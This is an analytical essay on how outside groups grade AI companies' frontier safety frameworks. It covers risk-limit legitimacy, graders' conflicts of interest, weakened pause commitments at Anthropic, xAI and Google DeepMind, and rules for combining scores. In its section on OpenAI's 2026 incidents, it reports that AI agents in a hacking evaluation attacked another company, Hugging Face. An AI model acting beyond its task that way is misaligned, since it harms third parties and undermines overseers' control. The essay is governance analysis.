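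A grader who cares only about the level of risk would give this limit full marks. Another might object that the founders had no standing to decide how much danger strangers should live with, however low they set it. This question of legitimacy is harder for AI companies than for airlines, because passengers accept a small risk in exchange for a flight. Someone who catches an engineered virus hasn't accepted any risk, and may live in a country where the company has no customers.

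Legitimacy also matters in practice, because a company that sets its own limit can gain by loosening it and needs nobody's permission to do so. Anthropic, for example, removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do by publishing a new version of its policy.

### What graders ask about process

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted part of this argument. They promised to define their thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", and to explain how they chose them. Each company decides whom it trusts and when its government's input is appropriate, and none of them promised to consult the public.

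Most grading schemes pay little attention to who sets the limit.

| Scheme | What it asks about who sets the limit |
|---|---|
| SaferAI | Whether the company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators, and whether it justified departing from other industries' norms |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether, and how, governments and other outsiders influence the decision to proceed |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Mainly whether the company has endorsed a statement that makes superintelligence conditional on public support |
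| GovAI rubric | Nothing |
| METR's nine elements | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing directly |

All twelve companies that SaferAI scored had signed the Seoul commitments, but only Google DeepMind got any marks for consulting the public or regulators. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for using "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" to inform its thresholds. Neither is a consultation, and the members of an industry forum are mostly the companies creating the risk. Some companies may have taken private advice from their governments that their frameworks don't mention, but they had also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds.

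SaferAI's criterion on other industries' norms is a rough proxy for legitimacy, since regulators and the public have argued over the norms in aviation and nuclear power for decades. But the companies' zeros on this criterion add little information, because a company that doesn't state a probability has nothing to compare with those norms.

The two criteria make up 1.75% of SaferAI's total score. Google DeepMind's score of 10% added less than a tenth of a point to its total, so who set the limit currently has no effect on the ranking.

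SaferAI gives more weight, 5%, to oversight by a board committee and by bodies outside the board. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, though its board can reverse them. Anthropic sends its reports on capabilities and safeguards to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, and consults it on changes to the policy. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils, but version 3 of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides.

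These arrangements make it easier to hold someone responsible for a bad decision, but they don't give a voice to the people outside the company who would bear the risk.

The GovAI rubric has the same gap. Alaga and colleagues note that each developer currently decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, but none of their 21 indicators covers how it decides. A company scores better on their expert review indicator if it asks academics, think tanks or campaigners whether its framework would work. Those experts could tell Larch that its filters are weak, but they couldn't consent to the risk on anyone else's behalf.

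### How Britain sets limits on nuclear risk

British nuclear regulation is one example of a public process. A public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station ran from 1983 to 1985. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, a public regulator, publish guidance on how much risk from nuclear stations was tolerable. The Executive published a first version in 1988, invited comments and issued a revision in 1992. It defined a tolerable risk as one that people will live with for the sake of a benefit, provided they trust that someone is controlling it properly.

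The two nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite follow this approach, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation now applies them. An operator needs a licence from the Office and must submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its plant is safe enough. Even when the risk is below the upper limit, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

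In Britain, therefore, engineers who know the plant estimate the risk, and a public body sets the limit. AI companies currently do both jobs.

AI regulators probably could not copy this directly. The Sizewell inquiry took more than two years, while Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy in under three years. People who live near a power station can also attend a hearing about it, but a model can affect almost everyone. Even in nuclear power, national regulators have trouble with risks that cross borders. Some Welsh farmers faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012 because of the Chernobyl accident, though they had no influence over how the Soviet Union ran its reactors.

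### The case for leaving it to governments

Some people would say that a company's own document is the wrong place to look for legitimacy, because only a government can bind every developer at once, and voters can remove a government. If twelve companies each consulted the public, the result would be twelve different limits that the public had no power to enforce.

Marks for consultation might also reward consultation done for show. Larch could write its own question, put it to 500 of its customers and announce that 90% were content. Under SaferAI's criterion, as worded, a company earns credit for consulting and doesn't have to act on the answers.

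Alaga and colleagues come close to this view. They conclude that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", and that governments should ultimately judge whether a framework is adequate, with input from academics and civil society. This may explain why their rubric has no indicator for who sets the limit.

The argument's weakness is that governments have mostly left the decision to companies. California lets developers define their own thresholds, and the EU lets them propose their own risk tiers. When governments do step in, they may act case by case. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Such an order overrides a company's judgement about one model but doesn't set an acceptable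 level of risk for other developers.

The companies have not settled who should decide either. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they support the option to slow or pause frontier development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time. The institute points out that these proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would adjudicate.

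A company that only waits for the government may also lose marks. The institute's 2026 index describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" and recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek do more of their own safety research. This is compatible with thinking that governments should set the limit, as they do for nuclear power, where an operator that only waited for instructions would not get a licence.

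A limit on risk is mostly a judgement about values, which weakens the other argument for leaving limits to developers, that they know their models best and a regulator without that knowledge might set a foolish limit. Testing a model doesn't make someone better at deciding how many deaths are too many. Britain's nuclear operators know their plants better than the regulator does, but that isn't treated as a reason to let them set the limit.

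The argument is harder to dismiss for capability thresholds. Someone has to translate a limit on risk into test results, and for now developers are best placed to do that. A public body could reasonably set the limit, and the company could publish the calculation behind its thresholds for the regulator to check.

In the meantime, a grader could ask a company to disclose who set its limit, whom they consulted, what those people advised and who can change it. The answers would take a few paragraphs. The grader could print them beside the score, where readers would notice them, instead of counting them as less than 2% of it.

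### Asking the public

The Future of Life Institute has made the most prominent attempt to bring public opinion into the argument. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely.

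The institute released a national US poll at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% supported robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which would count people who have no opinion or want modest rules as opponents of a race. The 64% is better evidence of what people think.

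Neither figure helps much with setting a risk limit. Someone can want robust regulation and have no view on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year is low enough. To find out what risk people would accept, researchers would have to ask them to weigh small probabilities of mass death against benefits such as new medicines, and the wording could change the answers a lot. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 sounds much safer than a 1 in 100 chance over a century, though they are almost the same.

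AI companies can consult the public, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for how a chatbot should behave. A similar exercise on risk would need more preparation because participants would first have to understand the threats, but juries regularly absorb complicated evidence.

### SaferAI and G42

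Graders need some standing too. They don't impose risk on anyone, but their grades can influence regulators, investors and recruits, so readers need to know what interests the graders have.

The clearest conflict of interest in any of the schemes is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement in a one-sentence footnote that appears twice. Readers can't tell from the footnote which provisions SaferAI worked on, whether G42 paid, or whether anyone who helped draft the framework also scored it. They reviewed one another's scores, and all of them had worked at SaferAI.

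G42's management risk committee and annual external audits contribute about 3.7 of its 24 points under SaferAI's weights. Without them, G42 would fall behind Meta and be about level with Google DeepMind. An experienced adviser could draft both provisions in an afternoon. They may also be what a careful company should adopt, so the score could be fair even though the grader had an interest in it.

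The conflict has little effect on SaferAI's broader findings. G42 alone set the peer ceiling on three criteria, and leaving it out would lower the 54% ceiling by only about 1.5 points. An outside group could settle whether the conflict affected G42's scores by rescoring it on all 65 criteria, which would take a twelfth of the effort of the original study.

The GovAI rubric makes such conflicts more likely. Alaga and colleagues want independent experts to review a framework while the company is drafting it and again at each update. A company that invites SaferAI to comment on a draft would therefore earn credit for external scrutiny, but SaferAI would become a less independent judge of the result. If many companies followed this advice, graders would need a rule against scoring frameworks they had worked on.

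### The institute and its own statement

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. One of the ten indicators under Information Sharing in its index is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence. The index's entry for that indicator describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and doesn't mention that the institute organised it.

Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed. Six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI have also signed, but none of those companies' leaders has. The institute lists no signatories from the other five companies.

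The indicator probably has little effect on the grades. Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing, the same as xAI and Alibaba, which had no signatories. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and raising it from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points. That is still more than the 0.02 points by which OpenAI missed a C+.

There is a case for including signatures, because they are public and a company's willingness to support restraint is relevant to its safety. But a careful developer might reject the statement because it thinks a ban would hand the lead to less careful ones. If the index marks that company down, the grade reflects agreement with a policy as well as safety. The institute could avoid most of this problem by disclosing that it organised the statement, or by listing signatures without asking reviewers to grade them.

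Lobbying raises a similar difficulty. The institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and another of its indicators covers companies' positions on safety laws. If a company opposes a bill the institute supports, reviewers chosen by the institute will judge that opposition.

The institute says it selected its seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Stuart Russell, signed the statement, and Hardin quotes him defending it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Signing it isn't a financial conflict, and AI safety experts can be expected to have opinions on superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

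Readers can't see how much they do, though, because individual grades are confidential. Confidentiality protects academics from pressure by companies whose funding or model access they may need. The institute could keep that protection and still publish the grades for each domain anonymously, to show whether one reviewer was far from the rest.

### Few graders and many ties

The organisations that grade frameworks are closely connected. Robert Trager, who joined the institute's panel in 2026, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and also holds a post at GovAI. SaferAI has worked with both the Oxford initiative and the institute. This isn't improper in a small field, but people who work together tend to share assumptions, so when three of these groups agree that a framework is weak, their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions would.

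Alaga and colleagues propose a rubric and suggest that companies could hire academics, civil society groups or an audit firm to apply it. These graders would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and would depend on the company's full cooperation. A firm that hopes to be hired again the next year also has a reason to grade leniently.

Government graders wouldn't face that commercial pressure, but governments are also customers. The institute's report describes how Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. If officials from the same government graded Anthropic's restrictions, they might be judging rules their colleagues wanted removed. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

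## Whether to grade the document or the company's conduct

Even a grader with no conflicts of interest has to decide whether to grade only the framework or also the company's conduct. In SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because its framework promises to protect employees who report breaches, including those who warn government agencies of an imminent threat to the public. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for Governance and Accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. These results are compatible because SaferAI's scorers read only the framework, while the institute's reviewers also looked at the company's structure, published policies and record.

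Grading only the framework lets a reviewer apply the same test to the same kind of evidence for every company. Stelling and colleagues found model cards, in which developers report a model's test results, hard to compare because even one company's cards vary in depth. They also chose to grade practices that they think companies should document publicly, so in their view a company that follows a practice privately but leaves it out of its framework still falls short.

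The argument for reading conduct is that promises cost little and don't prevent disasters unless someone acts on them. But outsiders learn about conduct mostly from the company itself. On the page where it logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses in the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
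- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A company that never checked its own compliance would have had no lapses to report, and might have looked more careful to a grader who relied on disclosures.

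After missing the deadline, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. That may have been sensible, but Anthropic received SaferAI's only 100% for testing frequency for a provision that includes the new interval. The score doesn't reflect that the company had missed a stricter deadline and then relaxed it.

Graders of conduct also have to decide whose conduct counts. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers decide how to deploy the models and which controls to add. This is a reasonable complaint about deployment safeguards, but it doesn't account for Mistral's F for Risk Assessment, since Mistral can test its models before anyone downloads them.

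### Do better documents go with better conduct?

The institute's Risk Assessment grades roughly measure conduct, because they don't count tests that companies have promised but not run. Five companies have both a Risk Assessment grade and a SaferAI score for their framework.

| Company | SaferAI's framework score | Index grade for Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
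| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D- |

The correlation between framework scores and testing grades is about 0.75, but with only five companies it could easily be due to chance. Both measures separate Anthropic from xAI, but Google DeepMind is a full grade above Meta on testing despite scoring a point lower on its framework.

The institute's own conclusion is more pessimistic. It found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and called stated commitments an unreliable guide to safety practices. That finding is about public statements and lobbying, so it is only indirect evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks.

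### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaces the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that requirement. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

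The difference matters most for the more dangerous capabilities. If a model could help a well-resourced team make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer protect the weights to roughly RAND's security level 4. Anthropic itself promises only to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as its current ones.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company pausing alone might not make the world safer. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

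In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. By the time an extensive laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. The federal government had also done little, and some safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

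In GovAI's review of the new policy, Williams and Freund mention another justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare this. A strict promise can therefore lead a company to assess risks less honestly.

The timing gives this concern some basis. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though its policy didn't yet require one.

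Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay, but only for a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards don't yet match theirs. It promises no delay in the more likely case, where some competitors are close behind and careless.

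Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still doesn't commit the company to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The table gives estimates of how version 3.0 would change the company's results under each scheme. Only the index entry is an actual grade, and its reviewers graded a later update of version 3, which kept the same approach.

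| Scheme and criterion | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR, halting development | Arguable | The remaining promises depend on competitors |
| GovAI, credibility | Lower | Staff could follow the policy and still release a model that Anthropic thinks poses a high risk |
| GovAI, feasibility | Higher | Anthropic promises less that it can't do alone |
| GovAI, compliance | Probably higher | Keeping the promises costs the company less |
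| GovAI, transparency | Higher | Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months |
| SaferAI, halting | Same or lower | The old promise scored 50%, but so did xAI's heavily hedged one |
| Index, Safety Frameworks | Rose from C+ to B- | Reviewers chose their own weights |

Anthropic's new policy is more feasible than its old one but less effective, and the GovAI rubric is useful because its graders would report both. They judge credibility by assuming that staff follow the framework. On that assumption, the old policy was safer because it required Anthropic to stop. Doubts about whether Anthropic would have stopped belong under compliance.

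Those doubts were reasonable. The old policy's marginal-risk clause already gave Anthropic a way out, and Williams and Freund had thought a real pause unlikely. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer supports the change but doesn't speak for Anthropic, concedes that readers could easily think the company was more tightly bound than it was.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version of Anthropic's framework, and they still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer the new version because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also list unilateral commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

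SaferAI's percentages would barely change, because the halting criterion is worth 3.25% of the total. If Anthropic's score on it fell from 50% to zero, its total would drop by only 1.6 points. That would put it behind OpenAI, but a reader who saw only the totals wouldn't guess that Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known commitment.

Anthropic would also gain a little credit for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings, a criterion on which every company had scored zero. It now says that external reviewers of its risk reports may publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, except for confidential information. A perfect score on that criterion would add less than 0.2 points, and the policy requires external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

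The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, which its reviewers said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's leading recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change. Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose in the same edition, so readers could not infer the institute's main complaint from the grade. The reviewers may have valued Anthropic's new reporting, or the panel's new member may have graded more generously.

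### xAI removes its draft thresholds

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

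Someone who read only the August document would find no sign of a problem, because it no longer contained the limits that Grok 4 had exceeded. xAI had labelled the first version a draft, and it may have removed the limits because it decided they were badly chosen. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they traced between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the limits because it had learned something or because they were inconvenient.

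Other promises became weaker in the final version too. The draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards, while the final version says only that it "may" show some of them unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may notify them. Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for:

- third-party verification of its safeguards
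- third-party replication of its tests
- external auditing
- escalation procedures
- information sharing

Together, the last four criteria are worth about 6% of the total, so losing 25 points on each would have lowered xAI's overall score by about 1.5 points. The criterion for third-party verification counts only when it beats the company's score for its own work. SaferAI's criteria picked up the weaker wording, but the release without a model card couldn't affect the score. xAI got 75%, the joint highest mark, for publicly reporting its risks, because it clearly lists the risks it covers. Its 25% for sharing evaluation results better reflected what it had done with Grok 4.

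The index's graders can mark a company down for what it releases. By mid-2026 they had given xAI a D- for Risk Assessment. The institute also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its deployment decisions. That finding came a year after Grok 4's release, so it would have been little help to anyone deciding whether to trust the company in July 2025.

### Google DeepMind's vaguer third version

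Google DeepMind's change from version 2.0 to 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework is a harder case because there is no known breach. Version 2.0 listed the evidence that the company would use to monitor a model after release, including misuse incidents, further tests and updated threat models. Version 3.0 replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". The company had also promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, in response to red-teaming and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, it "may" update them if it thinks this necessary. Version 3.0 also replaced two cyberattack thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none.

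Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores on four criteria:

| Criterion | Change that lowered the score | Share of total | Score for version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | Vaguer monitoring; optional updates to safety cases | 2.0% | 50% |
| Defining capability thresholds | Less precise definitions | 2.2% | 25% |
| Stating a risk tolerance in words | Less precise definitions; comparison with competitors | 2.3% | 10% |
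| Having a committee that advises on risk | Named councils became an "appropriate governance function" | 0.8% | 10% |

The four criteria are worth about 7% of the total, so a fall of 25 points on each would have lowered Google DeepMind's total score by 1.8 points. Even after losing marks, it shares the highest score for monitoring its safeguards. Someone comparing companies could therefore think it was among the leaders on a practice it had just described less clearly.

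Google DeepMind may still review the same evidence after each release and have only shortened the document, or it may have stopped those reviews. SaferAI's scorers can't tell which, and the index's reviewers would also have trouble, since companies rarely publish how often they revise a safety case.

The revision may not be purely a retreat. In its index, the institute credits Google DeepMind with updating its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Stelling and colleagues found it was the only company to cover all four risk domains they looked for. A framework can therefore cover more risks while committing the company to less on each.

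Stelling and colleagues contrast these unexplained changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, which the company explained publicly at length. An explanation doesn't make a weaker commitment stronger, but it lets readers check the reasoning, for example whether Anthropic's competitors are less careful.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether the scores predict trouble. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August and paused again in September after further incidents. Constantin reported that it had also begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

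Readers could not have predicted from SaferAI's ranking that OpenAI would be the company in trouble. OpenAI came second overall and first for covering known risks, partly because it divided loss of control into narrower dangers, such as a model undermining its safeguards. It also scored highest for assurance processes, the measures meant to show that a dangerous model won't cause harm.

The absolute scores were more useful. OpenAI had the highest score for assurance processes, at 30%, and the median was 6%. Stelling and colleagues called assurance processes the weakest part of risk treatment across the industry. OpenAI also tied for the lowest score, 10%, for stating how secure a model must be at each level of capability, although that criterion is mainly about theft. These results suggested that no company had shown it could control a misbehaving model, but they gave no reason to expect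 an incident at OpenAI in particular.

The index came closer. Using evidence collected before the attack, the institute advised OpenAI to assess internal risks earlier. That advice addressed the right stage of development, since the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But the advice followed from OpenAI's unusual openness, and OpenAI still ranked first in Risk Assessment.

One incident can't show which scheme predicts better. A fair test would need a record of incidents at every company, collected in the same way. Otherwise, the company that looks hardest for problems will appear to have the most. Companies currently decide for themselves how much to investigate and publish.

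The pauses also complicate the reviewers' complaint about weakened pledges. OpenAI was among the companies they criticised, yet it paused a few weeks later. This hardly proves that the pledges don't matter, because OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, whereas a pledge to pause is supposed to take effect before any harm. Still, a grader who read only the framework would miss that OpenAI had stopped some work to its own disadvantage.

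### What outside checks could add

Outside checks could close some of the gap between what companies promise and what they do, but different checks would catch different failures. The table considers whether compliance reviews, or California's SB 53, would have caught the cases above. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own frameworks and requires them to justify material changes. The table assumes that both checks had covered every company at the time. The answers on fines are tentative because it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

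| Case | Compliance review | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests | Would catch it | Possible fine, though the breach was minor |
| xAI's missing model card | Would catch it | Probable fine if the promise was in force |
| Google DeepMind's vaguer wording | Would miss it, because the company can comply with the new text | No fine, but a duty to publish a justification |
| Anthropic's withdrawn pause | Would miss it | No fine, and Anthropic published its reasons |
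| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Would catch it only if the framework covered the security of tests | Unclear |

Compliance reviews and fines are best suited to cases like xAI's, where a company made a specific promise and apparently broke it. They do little about a company that weakens its promise first. The duty to justify changes helps more there, because it forces the company to give reasons that outsiders can criticise. Anthropic gave such reasons voluntarily.

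A fine also depends on which document contains the promise. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its highest-priority catastrophic risks and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic could break a promise in the better-known policy without risking a fine. Graders who score the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore be scoring promises that no regulator enforces. The goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap are weaker still, since the company says they aren't hard commitments.

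Anthropic's annual outside review is similarly limited. It covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a risk report without judging whether its conclusions were sound.

The external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would go further. Reviewers would see a nearly complete version, assess the reasoning and publish their disagreements. They couldn't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers. For now, though, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, as Williams and Freund point out.

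Risk reports also make some conduct easier to grade without an auditor. Anthropic promises to keep its practices consistent with each report or to disclose noteworthy deviations in a later one. If it keeps that promise, graders can compare successive reports. This method depends on Anthropic noticing and admitting its own failures, as it did when its tests were three days late.

Illinois plans to require audits from 2028 under SB 315, one of the state laws that the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers as background. Companies could then no longer choose whether to be audited. The value of the audits will depend on whether auditors review adequacy as well as compliance.

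Auditors will also need to know which version of a policy to check against. For Anthropic's decisions in 2026, that would be the version in force on the day of each decision. They would also need to read any changes made just before an important decision. In May 2025, for example, the same month it first put its security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, explaining that the threats behind the standard didn't call for protection against them. An auditor who checked only the new wording would not have to assess that explanation.

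## How the parts are added up, and why the rankings disagree

A grader who wants a single result needs a rule for combining the marks. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both use averages, METR doesn't total its elements, and GovAI advises against an overall grade.

The best rule depends on how the parts work together to prevent harm. Some parts prevent harm only if the others also work. Suppose a company's tests spot 90% of dangerous models, its managers act on half of the warnings, and its safeguards hold 90% of the time. If these three steps fail independently, the company contains only about 40% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9). The average of the three numbers is 77%, which makes the company look much safer than it is.

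Other parts work like layers. If one filter stops 80% of attacks and a second independently stops 80% of the rest, together they stop 96%. Multiplying the two scores would give 64%, which is too low. A strong layer can also make up for a weak one. Frameworks contain both chains and layers, so neither rule fits every part.

### Averaging or multiplying GovAI's grades

Alaga and colleagues describe a framework that gets an A for five of their seven criteria and an F for the two effectiveness criteria, credibility and robustness. They say such a framework would not be praiseworthy. But if an A is worth 5 and an F is worth 0, its average is 3.6, between a C and a B. A company could get that grade by openly publishing and faithfully following a framework that wouldn't prevent a disaster.

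In a footnote, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead. This framework would then score zero, because its effectiveness is zero.

Multiplying makes sense for effectiveness and adherence, since a framework keeps risk down only if it would work and the company follows it. It makes less sense for assurance, because a company that faithfully follows an excellent framework but lets nobody check would score zero, the same as a company whose framework is useless.

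Multiplying the grades can also make the ranking depend on which numbers stand for the letters. If F is 0 and A is 5, a framework with an F for effectiveness and As in the other two categories scores 0, and one with three Es scores 1. If F is 1 and A is 6, the first scores 36 and the second scores 8. Adding one to every grade wouldn't change the order under an average.

Larch, the invented company whose framework was graded before and after an audit, is an example of what each rule can hide. The audit exposed problems with adherence but raised the grades for robustness and external scrutiny.

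| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Adherence | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Assurance | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average of all known grades | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Product of the three categories | 6.75 | 8.0 |

The average is a D before and after the audit, and the product rises, although the auditors found Larch much less likely to keep its promises than its framework suggested. The product doesn't reflect this, partly because the F for compliance is first averaged with two better adherence grades. Multiplying all seven criteria would avoid that, but Larch would then score zero before the audit for its F in external scrutiny, and zero after it for its F in compliance.

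The average before the audit also leaves out empowerment, which the graders couldn't judge from the text. If they had counted the missing grade as an F, Larch would have started at 1.7 and appeared to improve.

### Weights that cannot change a ranking

The footnote's formula multiplies the weighted category scores: (weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance). Alaga and colleagues offer it as a way to emphasize some categories and discourage low scores in any of them. It does discourage low scores, but the weights can't emphasize one category over another, because they multiply together into one number that is the same for every company. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every company's score and leaves the order unchanged.

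Exponents would have the intended effect. Suppose Cedar scores 2 for effectiveness, 4 for adherence and 4 for assurance, and Birch scores 3 for each.

| Rule | Cedar | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 32 | 27 | Cedar |
| Product with effectiveness weighted three times | 96 | 81 | Cedar |
| Product with effectiveness squared | 64 | 81 | Birch |
| Plain average | 3.3 | 3.0 | Cedar |
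| Average with effectiveness weighted three times | 2.8 | 3.0 | Birch |

The choice of rule often matters less than in this example. Alaga and colleagues include sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks, and averaging the three category grades puts the frameworks in the same order as multiplying them. The rankings differ mainly when a company is strong in one category and weak in another.

### SaferAI's ranking without governance

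The table below applies different rules to the rounded scores that Stelling and colleagues publish for SaferAI's four equally weighted dimensions. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, so it gives the same order as the product but stays on the percentage scale. The last column counts only each company's weakest dimension.

| Company | Published average | Average without governance | Geometric mean | Weakest dimension |
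|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29.3% | 32.4% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.7% | 33.0% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 19.7% | 23.0% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23.3% | 20.8% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16.7% | 17.1% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 8% |
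| Naver | 10% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5% |

Someone might leave governance out because they want to know only how well a framework identifies and controls dangers, or because they think governance provisions are easy to write and hard to check. Without governance, OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, falls from third to fifth, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie for third.

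Giving governance less weight is enough to change the ranking. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, OpenAI leads when governance counts for less than about 19% of the total, compared with 25% now. Meta passes G42 when governance counts for less than about 14%. SaferAI had no strong reason to choose 25% over 19%, and nobody else has shown which is better.

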